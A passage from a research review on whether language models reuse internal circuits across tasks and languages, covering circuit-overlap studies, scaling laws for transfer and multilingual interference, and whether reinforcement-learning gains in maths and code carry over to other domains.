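The second comparison was between two tasks that linguists might expect to overlap, because sentences and arithmetic expressions both have parts nested inside other parts. The models had to identify which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first, and to analyse a short sentence in a similar way. The circuit for each task did poorly on the other. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models could be combining memorised results and rules of thumb instead of analysing arithmetic step by step.

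Arithmetic may still depend on learning English despite the low overlap here, because patching finds only the components that behave differently on the two prompts in a pair. If a component processes the words "the answer to" the same way in both prompts, swapping its output changes nothing, so it scores zero even if the task requires it. The circuits therefore leave out much of what a model needs to understand a prompt, and those missing components are the ones that two tasks posed in English are most likely to share.

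### One grammatical feature in many languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for representations shared across languages. They studied three grammatical patterns in 15 languages, though not every pattern in every language. One pattern was subject-verb agreement, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are".

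A model's internal state at a given layer is a long list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers searched for a single direction in that space that controls whether the model expects a singular or a plural verb. They then took the state b from one sentence and the state s from its partner, and replaced b's position along the direction a with that of s:

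new state = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Suppose the state has only two numbers, with b = (3, 5), s = (−2, 9) and a = (1, 0). The new state is (−2, 5), with the first number taken from the partner sentence and the second unchanged. If the model switches from "is" to "are", the direction a carries information the model uses to choose the verb.

To test for sharing, the researchers found the direction using one language and applied it in another. Across four models, a direction learned from one language changed the choice of word in others, significantly more than in two control tests. One control paired the sentences with unrelated, ungrammatical answers, and the other applied the direction to a different grammatical pattern. The effect largely persisted when the researchers changed the answer words. This matters because the example sentences were close translations of each other, so the direction might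 have captured particular words instead of grammar.

The effect was greater between languages with similar grammar, for every pattern and sentence position tested. Being in the same language family predicted the effect less reliably. The researchers had expected small models to share more, since they have less room for separate mechanisms, but found no significant effect of size alone.

This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than two lists of components would be, because the later parts of the model respond to the same direction in both languages. But the evidence covers only three narrow patterns and leaves out most of a language, including its vocabulary.

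### When overlap overstates sharing

The amount of overlap depends heavily on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits in five models for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles, the name task from GPT-2 and school science questions. At the level of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, circuits for two tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 with one common method. At the level of individual neurons, nearly all pairs of tasks had an index close to zero. The exception was two question sets from the same science benchmark.

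The researchers then removed each circuit and measured the damage. If the addition circuit really belonged to addition, removing it should harm addition more than removing the circuit for logic puzzles does. They used two methods of finding circuits, and the difference between removing a task's own circuit and another task's was as follows:

| Parts counted | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
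| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 29.4 percentage points | 26.8 percentage points |

Heads and MLP blocks that looked like part of the mechanism for one task were thus about equally necessary for the others. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six tasks had 17 components in common. Fourteen of these were MLP blocks, half of the model's total. Each block contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks may share a block without using the same neurons. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever words mattered for the task.

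Addition was a partial exception. When the researchers removed the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average.

Counting neurons doesn't settle the matter either. The neurons that recur in at least half of a task's examples typically make up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 89% for attention heads and MLP blocks. A neuron-level circuit may therefore reflect particular questions more than the task as a whole. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks didn't inflate their 78% figure. But they didn't check whether unrelated tasks in the same model also needed the 25 shared heads.

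Researchers can also mistake two mechanisms for one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as circuits found for each task separately. But each separate circuit failed on the other task. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

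The mixed circuit mostly combined the separate box and addition circuits. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both, 55% only to the box circuit, 15% only to the addition circuit and 2% to neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores might conclude that one mechanism did both tasks.

Rai and colleagues found similar variety within single tasks. They rewrote tasks without changing the underlying question, for example by varying the word order or the number of people in a story, and found a circuit for each version. Of the 136 pairs of versions they compared, each circuit worked for the other version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. The 86 one-way cases could mean that one mechanism includes the other. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 on recalling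 the eighth.

A capability with a single name may therefore consist of several partly overlapping mechanisms, and two capabilities may overlap in only some of them. This would fit the sampling theory of test scores, in which each test draws on many small processes.

A single attention head can also do different things in different tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* describes prompts that state which links exist between three points, A, B and C. One instruction asks about the link from A to B, and another about the link from B to C. In the models Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers made each model answer the other question by changing activity in an early layer, without changing the written instruction. The same later heads then responded to a different link, and their effect on the components after them changed too.

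The size of that second change varied between Gemma and Qwen. The researchers predicted how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one. Using measurements from the matching task instead of an average over both tasks reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen.

But a change of role doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. A head that retrieves whichever fact the instruction calls for is a general tool, and so is a mover head that copies a name in one task and a colour in another. Such a head would be useful to a model learning a new task because it can handle different inputs. The overlap is misleading only if the head carries out unrelated computations that the model had to learn separately, and we can't tell whether it does by counting shared heads.

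### When overlap understates sharing

Circuits can also look different when the computation is the same. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave five small Pythia models a copying task. The model reads a sequence of unrelated words, then sees the start of the sequence again and must produce the word that came next. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They extracted 75 circuits, three for each combination of model and type of word list.

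A circuit found with words of one frequency generally worked for words of other frequencies, even though the circuits for rare and common words contained different connections and those for rare words were larger. Overlap alone would have suggested that the models had developed specialised mechanisms. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The researchers also swapped internal activity between runs with rare and common words, and the model could use activity from either.

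Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency produced different circuits. Networks often contain several routes that can do the same job, and this search method removes connections one at a time, so a small difference in the examples can change which route remains. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. The tests correctly found two mechanisms. For the copying task, the tests could have missed very small differences or specialisation inside a single component.

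The choice of method can affect the measured overlap more than the choice of task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied two methods of finding circuits to the same task, and the results had an average overlap index of only 0.23 at the level of heads and blocks. One of those methods gave an index of 0.56 for two different tasks. A low index from two studies that used different methods is therefore very weak evidence that the tasks use different parts.

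The Jaccard index also gives every part the same weight. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks. Two circuits could share those few connections but differ in hundreds of minor ones, and their index would be low even though they shared the most important parts. The swap test is better evidence than a count of shared parts because it shows whether one task's circuit can perform the other task.

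### Removing one skill and keeping another

Researchers can also test for shared parts by pruning a network. They delete the parts that matter least for one skill, then check how well the network still performs another. If the two skills relied on entirely separate parts, the pruned network should lose the second.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using the small networks they had trained on parity puzzles. After pruning a network for one skill, they could often still recover another. How much they could recover varied with the random seed, the number that sets a network's random starting point.

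A surviving skill may use the same computation as the skill that the researchers kept, or it may only depend on nearby parts that they didn't prune. Either way, the variation between seeds means that whether two skills are entangled depends partly on chance during training. Most studies of large language models examine a single trained copy of each model because training another would be expensive, so their findings about which skills share parts might not hold in a second copy trained on the same data.

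### From shared parts to the cost of learning

All the evidence in this section comes from networks that had already learned the skills in question, apart from one attempt to follow circuits through training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined saved versions of a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, from different stages of pretraining. Circuits for different examples of the same task were most alike within the first 32 billion tokens and became less alike afterwards. But the model performed at about chance level for most of its training, so changes in its circuits are hard to relate to what it was learning. The paper also measured similarity within tasks, which doesn't show whether learning one task helped the model learn another.

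None of these studies compared training runs with and without practice on the first skill, which is the comparison needed to measure how much that practice reduces later training. The work on number words suggests a useful version, in which some copies of a model practise sums in digits before all copies learn sums in English words. If the practised copies needed fewer examples, and the reduction was larger in those that reused more of their digit circuit, then overlap in a finished model would be a useful guide to how much training a skill requires. So far, the studies show that models often use common parts for different tasks, but not how much this reduces training.

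## Does training on many kinds of data at once help or interfere?

Researchers have compared training runs for a few kinds of data, mainly pairs of human languages and going from English to computer code. Most of these experiments score a model by its loss, the average error of its predictions on text it has not seen. A lower loss suggests better capabilities but doesn't guarantee reliable success on any particular kind of task.

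### Measuring transfer in units of data

A model trained on English can then learn Python from less code than a new model of the same size would need to do equally well. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) called the difference the "effective data transferred" in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*.

They trained transformers of many sizes on Python in three ways. Some started from scratch, some trained first on ordinary text, and some trained first on an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model, they calculated how much more Python a from-scratch model of the same size needed to reach the same loss.

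When Python was scarce, the results followed a simple formula:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, both measured in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word position. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula estimates that pretraining on text is worth about 142 million more characters of Python, or 475 times what the model was trained on. Hernandez and colleagues put this multiple at about 1,000, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two. With ten times as much Python, the transfer grows only 1.5-fold, and the multiple falls from 475 to about 72. With a model ten times larger and the same amount of Python, the transfer grows 2.4-fold.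 Pretraining on text therefore helps most when the model is large and has little Python to learn from.

Pretraining on the mixture of text and other code nearly quadruples the transfer in the same example, to about 545 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues had expected other programming languages to help more than they did, and concluded that training on Python itself is much better when possible.

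The text might have contained some Python, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. To check, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, about the amount of Python that training on the text alone had seemed to be worth to the larger models. If hidden Python explained the whole effect, this addition should have doubled the effective data. Instead, it grew 4.5-fold, so most of the effect was real transfer.

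The formula leaves out the data used in pretraining. The text collection held 24 billion characters, so a developer who wanted only Python would process all of it to save 142 million characters of code in the example. A developer who wanted English anyway would save the code without any extra pretraining, but the saving equals only 0.6% of the text. Effective data transferred measures how much less Python data a model needs after pretraining on text. That reduction can be large even when the total data needed to learn both English and Python falls only slightly.

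### Where the head start runs out

When there was plenty of Python data to train on, pretraining on English could do harm. The smallest models, with about a million parameters, reached a lower loss when they learned Python from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", as if pretraining had fixed the weights in a state that suits English and adapts poorly. They say better tuning might prevent it and large models might behave differently.

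The 2021 formula also doesn't show how transfer depends on the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied this at Epoch AI by taking 15 saved versions of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuning each on five datasets. One of these, a collection of emails from the company Enron, had already been part of the pretraining text. He fitted the results with a different formula:

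loss = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. More pretraining shrinks the first term in the brackets but doesn't change G, the "transfer gap". Only fine-tuning data can reduce the effect of G.

By the end of pretraining, the first term had shrunk to about 0.05. G was 2.57 for invented biographies from a fictional world, so more pretraining on the same text could remove at most 2% of the avoidable loss. For recent mathematics papers, G was only 0.17, and the limit is about 20%.

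The gap is an imperfect measure of how different two kinds of data are. Barnett expected a large gap for the genome of a domestic cat, but it was only 0.55, compared with 1.31 for a statistics textbook. He attributes this to the genome's high E of 2.68, which suggests that the genome has little structure for the model to learn, whatever data it trains on.

In a theoretical study, *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026) analyze when pretraining makes error fall at a faster rate as data grows, in addition to giving the learner a head start. Their learner predicts weighted sums, and the true weights are the same in the pretraining and target data. Using both datasets gives a faster rate than using either alone only if their inputs vary in sufficiently different ways and the amount of pretraining data falls within a certain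 range. For one choice of values, ignoring constant factors, a learner with a million target examples needs between about 16,000 and a million pretraining examples to get the faster rate. Outside that range, combining the datasets can still reduce the error, but it can't improve the rate.

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, applied the idea of effective data to several tasks learned at once. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with about 3 billion parameters on equal amounts of general instructions, maths and code, then varied the amount of one kind at a time. Tripling the general instructions also reduced the error on maths and code, perhaps because the maths and code problems were written as instructions too.

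The formula that Li and colleagues fitted, however, implies very little transfer. At its stated values, adding 1.32 million tokens of the other two kinds of data helps as much as adding about 340 tokens of instructions, 200 of code or 20 of maths, depending on the task. These figures are weak evidence, because Li and colleagues fitted five parameters to five runs for each kind of data and kept the amount of other data constant in those runs. If the figures are roughly right, one explanation is that the model had already learned in pretraining most of what the three tasks share.

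### Which languages help each other

Languages allow a broader test because researchers can train on many pairs of them and compare the results on one scale. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their training text covered more than 400 languages, and they tested the models on 48.

To see how much a source language helps a target language, they first trained a model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone and recorded its loss. They then trained a second model of the same size on an equal mixture of the two languages until it reached the same loss on the target language. The transfer score can be written as

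score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs ÷ tokens the monolingual model needs)

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, it has used the same 42 billion target tokens as the monolingual model, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the source language has replaced a quarter of the target text, and the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5, which means interference.

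Related languages tended to help each other, including Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese; Swedish and Norwegian; and Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five best sources for 19 of 30 target languages, and French for 16. Urdu and Pashto interfered strongly with all the other languages.

Most pairs nonetheless seem to have interfered at least slightly. The average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script, which means the bilingual model needed about 12% more target text than the monolingual one. For languages with different scripts, the average was −0.39, or about 20% more text. Belonging to the same language family also helped, but less than sharing a script. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a common script helps because the languages can share tokens. French and English both use the word "nation", for example, while Russian writes its equivalent in different letters. Some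 of the transfer may therefore come from shared spelling. Boguraev and colleagues, by contrast, found grammatical representations that were more alike in languages with similar grammar.

How much one language helped another did not predict how much the second helped the first (the correlation across all pairs was −0.11). French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi did not, and neither did Russian and Vietnamese.

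The full table has 1,444 entries covering 38 languages, but Longpre and colleagues measured at most 90 of them directly, all for pairs drawn from ten widely used languages. They estimated the rest from an experiment that needed less compute, in which they fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language and recorded how its loss changed on the others. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in measured pairs held back as a test. Urdu and Pashto weren't among the ten languages, so the finding that they interfere with everything is an extrapolation.

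Model size changed the results more than longer training did. The gap between helpful pairs, such as Spanish for Portuguese, and interfering pairs, such as English for Chinese, appeared early in training and then changed little. In larger models, helpful pairs helped slightly more, and pairs that interfered in small models had scores much closer to zero.

### What adding languages costs

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on equal shares of between 4 and 50 languages. They described the loss on each language with a formula in which K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens per language:

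loss = L + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss that remains no matter how large the model and its dataset become. The exponent φ was 0.11, which means that languages interfere with each other, since each language's loss rises as more languages share a model of fixed size. The exponent ψ was −0.04, which means that languages also help each other, since the model needs slightly less text in each language when it also learns others.

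Suppose a developer has a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens in each of ten languages, and wants to cover 40 languages without a higher loss on any of them. According to the formula, doing this with the least compute requires increasing the model's size 1.4-fold, to 2.8 billion parameters, and the total text 2.74-fold, from 200 to 548 billion tokens. Each language then gets 13.7 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, almost a third less.

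Training computation is roughly proportional to model size times total tokens, so it grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.84. Four separate models, each covering ten languages, would take four times the original computation. Training one model on all the languages uses 32% less text but only 4% less computation. The other rows below follow from the same exponents.

| Increase in languages | Model size | Text per language | Total computation | Computation with separate models |
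|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 4-fold | 1.40 | 0.69 | 3.84 | 4 |
| 10-fold | 1.75 | 0.53 | 9.3 | 10 |

In terms of computation, this is closer to the contingent world than to the deep one. The data saving is much larger, and it matters most for languages with little text. The computation saving is also fragile. Multiplying the number of languages by k multiplies the required model size by k^0.24 and the text needed per language by k^−0.27. The saving comes from the small difference in size between these exponents, so a modest error in either could turn it into a loss.

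The formula assumes that developers use equal amounts of text in every language and never repeat any. But the study's dataset had only 0.03% as much Swahili text as English, and repeating the Swahili text many times brought diminishing returns.

An existing multilingual model can still be a good starting point for a single language. For models with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning a multilingual model gave a lower loss than training from scratch until the budget reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Beyond that, training from scratch gave a lower loss. This resembles the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw, although Longpre and colleagues don't explain it. The comparison doesn't count the trillion tokens used to train the multilingual model.

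### A study that found almost nothing but interference

Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained separate small encoders on each of 83 languages and on every pair of them. Encoders fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas generative models write text from left to right. Each encoder had only two layers, partly to make training thousands of them practical and partly to magnify the effects of mixing languages.

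One study measured the proportional reduction in a model's loss on one language when it also learned a second. If the loss on Greek is 4.0 when the model learns Greek alone and 4.4 when it also learns Tamil, the score for Tamil's effect on Greek is (4.0 − 4.4)/4.0 = −0.1. All the scores were negative except the one for Croatian's effect on Bosnian, which was slightly positive.

Interference depended on direction, as in the *ATLAS* results. Welsh did little damage to other languages but was easily damaged by them. Languages with the same script interfered less with each other, but being in the same language family made no clear difference. Alastruey and colleagues also measured how similarly each of two existing multilingual sentence encoders represented translations of the same sentence, and found that this similarity did not predict interference. Two languages can therefore have similar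 representations in one trained model and still interfere when another model learns them together.

These results may not carry over to large generative models. A two-layer encoder has little capacity for two languages, and Longpre and colleagues found in *ATLAS* that interference shrinks as models grow. The two studies also make different comparisons. Alastruey and colleagues give a single training length, 10,000 steps, for all the small models. If the bilingual models had no extra steps, they got about half as much training in each language as the monolingual models did, so a pair could have a negative score in this study and a positive one in *ATLAS*. For example, if training on the second language is worth a quarter as much as the same amount of training on the first, the bilingual model has effectively had 50% + 12.5% = 62.5% of the monolingual model's training. Its loss is then higher,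 even though the second language helped.

The researchers then tested 24-layer encoders on recognising what a user wants from a short request. An encoder trained on Greek alone was right 45.8% of the time. Accuracy averaged 42.7% when they added one language that had shown low interference in the small models, and 40.2% when they added one that had shown high interference. With four extra languages, it fell to 36.4% for a low-interference group and 36.2% for a high-interference group. Adding more languages lowered accuracy far more than choosing high-interference ones did, though less training on Greek could explain much of the fall.

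### Text, images and medical scans

Text and images share less surface form than two languages do. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) studied models of several modalities (kinds of data, such as text and images). According to Barnett, they modelled what each modality contributed and how the modalities interacted, and found both competition, where training on several together worsened performance, and synergy, where it improved performance. Longpre and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Shukor and colleagues that extended such scaling laws to data mixtures for multimodal models.

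Measuring how much each kind of data helps with the others can help a developer divide a training budget. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) uses small training runs to estimate this transfer between kinds of medical image, then divides a fixed budget accordingly. At one intermediate budget, this gave an average loss of 0.0451, compared with 0.0671 when the budget was divided equally and 0.0799 when the method ignored transfer between kinds of image. The fitted formula also predicted a loss of 0.0227 for a budget not used in the fitting, and the measured loss was 0.0224. The study used only three-dimensional medical images, so the results don't show whether text and images help each other.

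### Why help and interference occur together

Two tasks can require similar changes to one part of a model and opposing changes to another. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient for task A implies raising the first by 3 units and the second by 1, written (3, 1). For task B, the changes are (−1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results estimates how a small training step for B affects A: 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. The negative result means the step slightly harms A, because the benefit from changing the second weight doesn't make up for the harm from changing the first. If the changes for B were (1, 2), the result would be 5, and training on B would help A.

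Real models have billions of weights, and the balance between help and interference can change during training. Training on two languages may push the weights that track who did what in a sentence in the same direction, but push those that choose the next word in conflicting directions. Such conflicts should be easier to resolve in a larger model, which has more room to handle the two languages separately. This fits the finding that interference shrinks with size. Similarly, Alastruey and colleagues cite work on machine translation in which giving individual languages, or groups of languages, their own parameters reduced interference.

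Common structure reduces the data each task needs, as the bounds for shared representations predict, and the negative ψ in the *ATLAS* formula is consistent with this. But the evidence for the whole explanation is indirect. The *ATLAS* formula describes losses, and other causes could produce the same exponents. Researchers have also grouped languages by how similar their gradients are, but Alastruey and colleagues say it is unclear how well these estimates reflect what happens when a model learns the languages together.

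### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison of joint and separate training can favour either one, depending on what is held constant. Suppose one model trains on 10 billion tokens of a single task, and a second model of the same size trains on that task and another.

If total computation stays the same, the joint model trains on only 5 billion tokens for each task, and it may do worse on both simply because it has had less training on them. If data per task stays the same, it trains on 20 billion tokens in total and uses twice the computation. That is a fair comparison with two separate models, but not with one. Even against two, the joint model has to fit both tasks into as many parameters as each separate model uses for one, which may make sharing look worse than it would with a slightly larger model.

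To measure how much compute joint training takes, researchers should instead fix the performance required on every task, choose the best model size and amount of data for each approach, and compare the joint model's compute with the separate models' combined total. The *ATLAS* calculation for adding languages comes close to this, but it fixes the loss rather than success on tasks. The joint and separate models also need equally careful tuning. Hernandez and colleagues used settings chosen for training on English from scratch, which may explain some of the harm they saw from pretraining.

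## Do gains from reinforcement learning carry over to untrained tasks?

After pretraining, companies now train models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as competition maths, programming and operating office software. If this training also improves a model at tasks it has never practised, a company can add many capabilities with little extra work, instead of having to build separate training for each one it wants.

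### What the training environments are for

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies' behaviour suggests that models generalise poorly. A supply chain of firms builds "environments", simulated settings in which a model practises a task and receives a score. Some environments train models to navigate a web browser, and others train them to write financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use, so Patel infers that models still lack the general learning ability people have. He argues that the environments would be pointless if models were about to gain that ability.

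Patel accepts that for common tools such as browsers, teaching a skill once is cheaper than having each user's copy of the model learn it on the job, but he says most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. For example, a biologist told him at a dinner that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a new training pipeline for every such task would cost more than it was worth.

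Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defends the opposite view in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compares the present with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did little for other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, although it had not been trained on that exact task. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from maths competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He says Anthropic builds training environments "because we want to generalize", not to cover each skill.

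Both accounts explain why companies build the environments. In Patel's account, a company builds one for Excel because no other training would teach Excel, while in Amodei's it builds one because a model needs variety to generalise. Amodei also reports that scores rise steadily with more reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, but this would happen even if the model learned each task separately. The accounts differ on tasks left out of training. If Amodei is right, a model should do better on those tasks as the number of environments grows.

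### From maths and code to law and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. They used 16 benchmarks in maths, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which included questions on medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

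Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the domains they were trained on. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while a version with 14 billion gained about 25 points on code and 24 elsewhere. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training domain.

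Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on maths gained 3.1 points on maths and lost 1.8 on everything else combined. Its gains on code didn't make up for its losses on the knowledge benchmarks, where the copy trained on code also got worse. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains spread between "structured" domains, where solutions follow exact logical steps, but don't spread from them to "unstructured" ones, where a reader has to interpret documents and weigh conflicting evidence.

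Two of their results complicate this conclusion. The copy trained on knowledge questions got significantly better at maths but worse on the knowledge benchmarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes the essentials of structured reasoning, but maths may be easy to improve in this model, whatever the training. When they repeated the maths training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 6.5 points on maths and a small but statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere.

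Knowledge benchmarks are also a hard test of transfer. Maths training can't teach a model which drug treats which disease, so the model might reason better afterwards without answering more medical questions correctly.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 20 open reasoning models. For most of the models that did well at maths, the gains did not transfer to other domains. The best predictor of transfer was the training method. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, whereas those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, often lost some.

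Huan and colleagues tested this directly by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on the same maths problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Another generated its own solutions and received a reward for each correct answer. Each figure below is the average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
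|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0%* |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

*The paper prints 60.0%, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.

Other evidence favours reinforcement learning over imitation. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to produce mathematical counterexamples that a program could check. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems outside the training data, from 83% to 88%. With imitation alone, its accuracy was 82%.

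The size of the transfer in the Qwen3-14B experiment is less certain. About two-thirds of the gain on other reasoning comes from one planning benchmark, where accuracy rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Imitation raised it about as much, to 68.6%. Maths problems are unlikely to have taught the model to plan this well. Before this training, the model may already have been able to do much of the planning but failed to give its answers in the format the test required.

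Huan and colleagues also introduce a "transferability index", the relative improvement on other tasks divided by the relative improvement on maths. The index can be misleading when the maths improvement is small. A copy trained to imitate shorter solutions improved its average maths score only from 27.7% to 32.3%, but its index for other reasoning was 742%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning.

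They attribute the different results to how far each method moves the model from its original state. Reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of the model's next words much less than imitation did. In maths it also changed the model's internal activity less, with an average shift of 8.5, compared with 19.2 for the imitation-trained copy in the table. But on tasks that need little reasoning, where the scores differed most, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2. Changes in internal activity therefore don't fully explain why one copy kept its abilities and the other lost them.

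The two groups' conclusions seem to conflict, but they tested different things. Huan and colleagues mainly compare reinforcement learning with imitation, whereas Hu and colleagues compare it with no further training. Their starting models also differed. A model that has only been pretrained may have many abilities it doesn't yet use reliably, so almost any further practice could help. The models that Hu's group trained could already follow instructions or write out their reasoning, so they had less to gain from learning to use existing abilities more reliably.

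### How pairs of skills interact

Researchers can test smaller differences between tasks by training the same model on different combinations of them. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the model's average percentage accuracy in each domain.

| Trained on | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
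|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Maths | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Maths and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Maths and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |

Training on either maths or puzzles improved performance on the other, but training on maths slightly harmed code. Training on both together harmed code far more than training on either alone. Puzzle scores were highest when the model trained only on puzzles. Training on all three domains gave the best overall average, 56.6%, but puzzle accuracy fell to 49.7%.

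The individual tests behind these averages are harder to interpret. Training on one set of maths problems raised accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, from 70% to 82%, but lowered it on MBPP, another programming test, from 65% to 39%. A general loss of programming ability should have lowered both scores. The benefit of code training for puzzles came entirely from one test, on which accuracy rose from 0.3% to 31%, while accuracy on the other puzzle test fell. A version of the model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions scored 31.5% on the first puzzle test before any of this reinforcement learning. Code training may therefore have taught the model little more than how to answer in an acceptable form.

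Li and colleagues show that a model's score can depend heavily on the template, the fixed wording that surrounds each question. Before training on one kind of puzzle, the model scored 64.8% on MBPP, a programming test. After training, it scored 51.8% with the template used in training, 64.4% with a second and 3.0% with a third, so the apparent damage to its programming almost disappears with the second template. In the instruction-trained version, changing the template cut accuracy on a maths test from 73.2% to 1.8%.

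The order of training can also affect whether one skill helps or harms another. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on one domain after another. Models trained on a single domain scored 82.8% on maths and 38.3% on science. Training on maths and then science gave slightly higher scores, 83.3% on maths and 40.8% on science. When science came first, the model lost much of its science ability during the maths training, and it finished with 77.8% on maths and 25.4% on science.

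Mixing the domains avoided much of this loss. A model trained on maths, science and logic puzzles together scored 80.4% on maths, 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic, compared with 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1% for specialists trained on one domain each. A model trained on science, then maths, then logic scored 27.0% on science and 63.8% on logic. A transfer test that uses only one training order could therefore find a benefit even if another order would lower scores.

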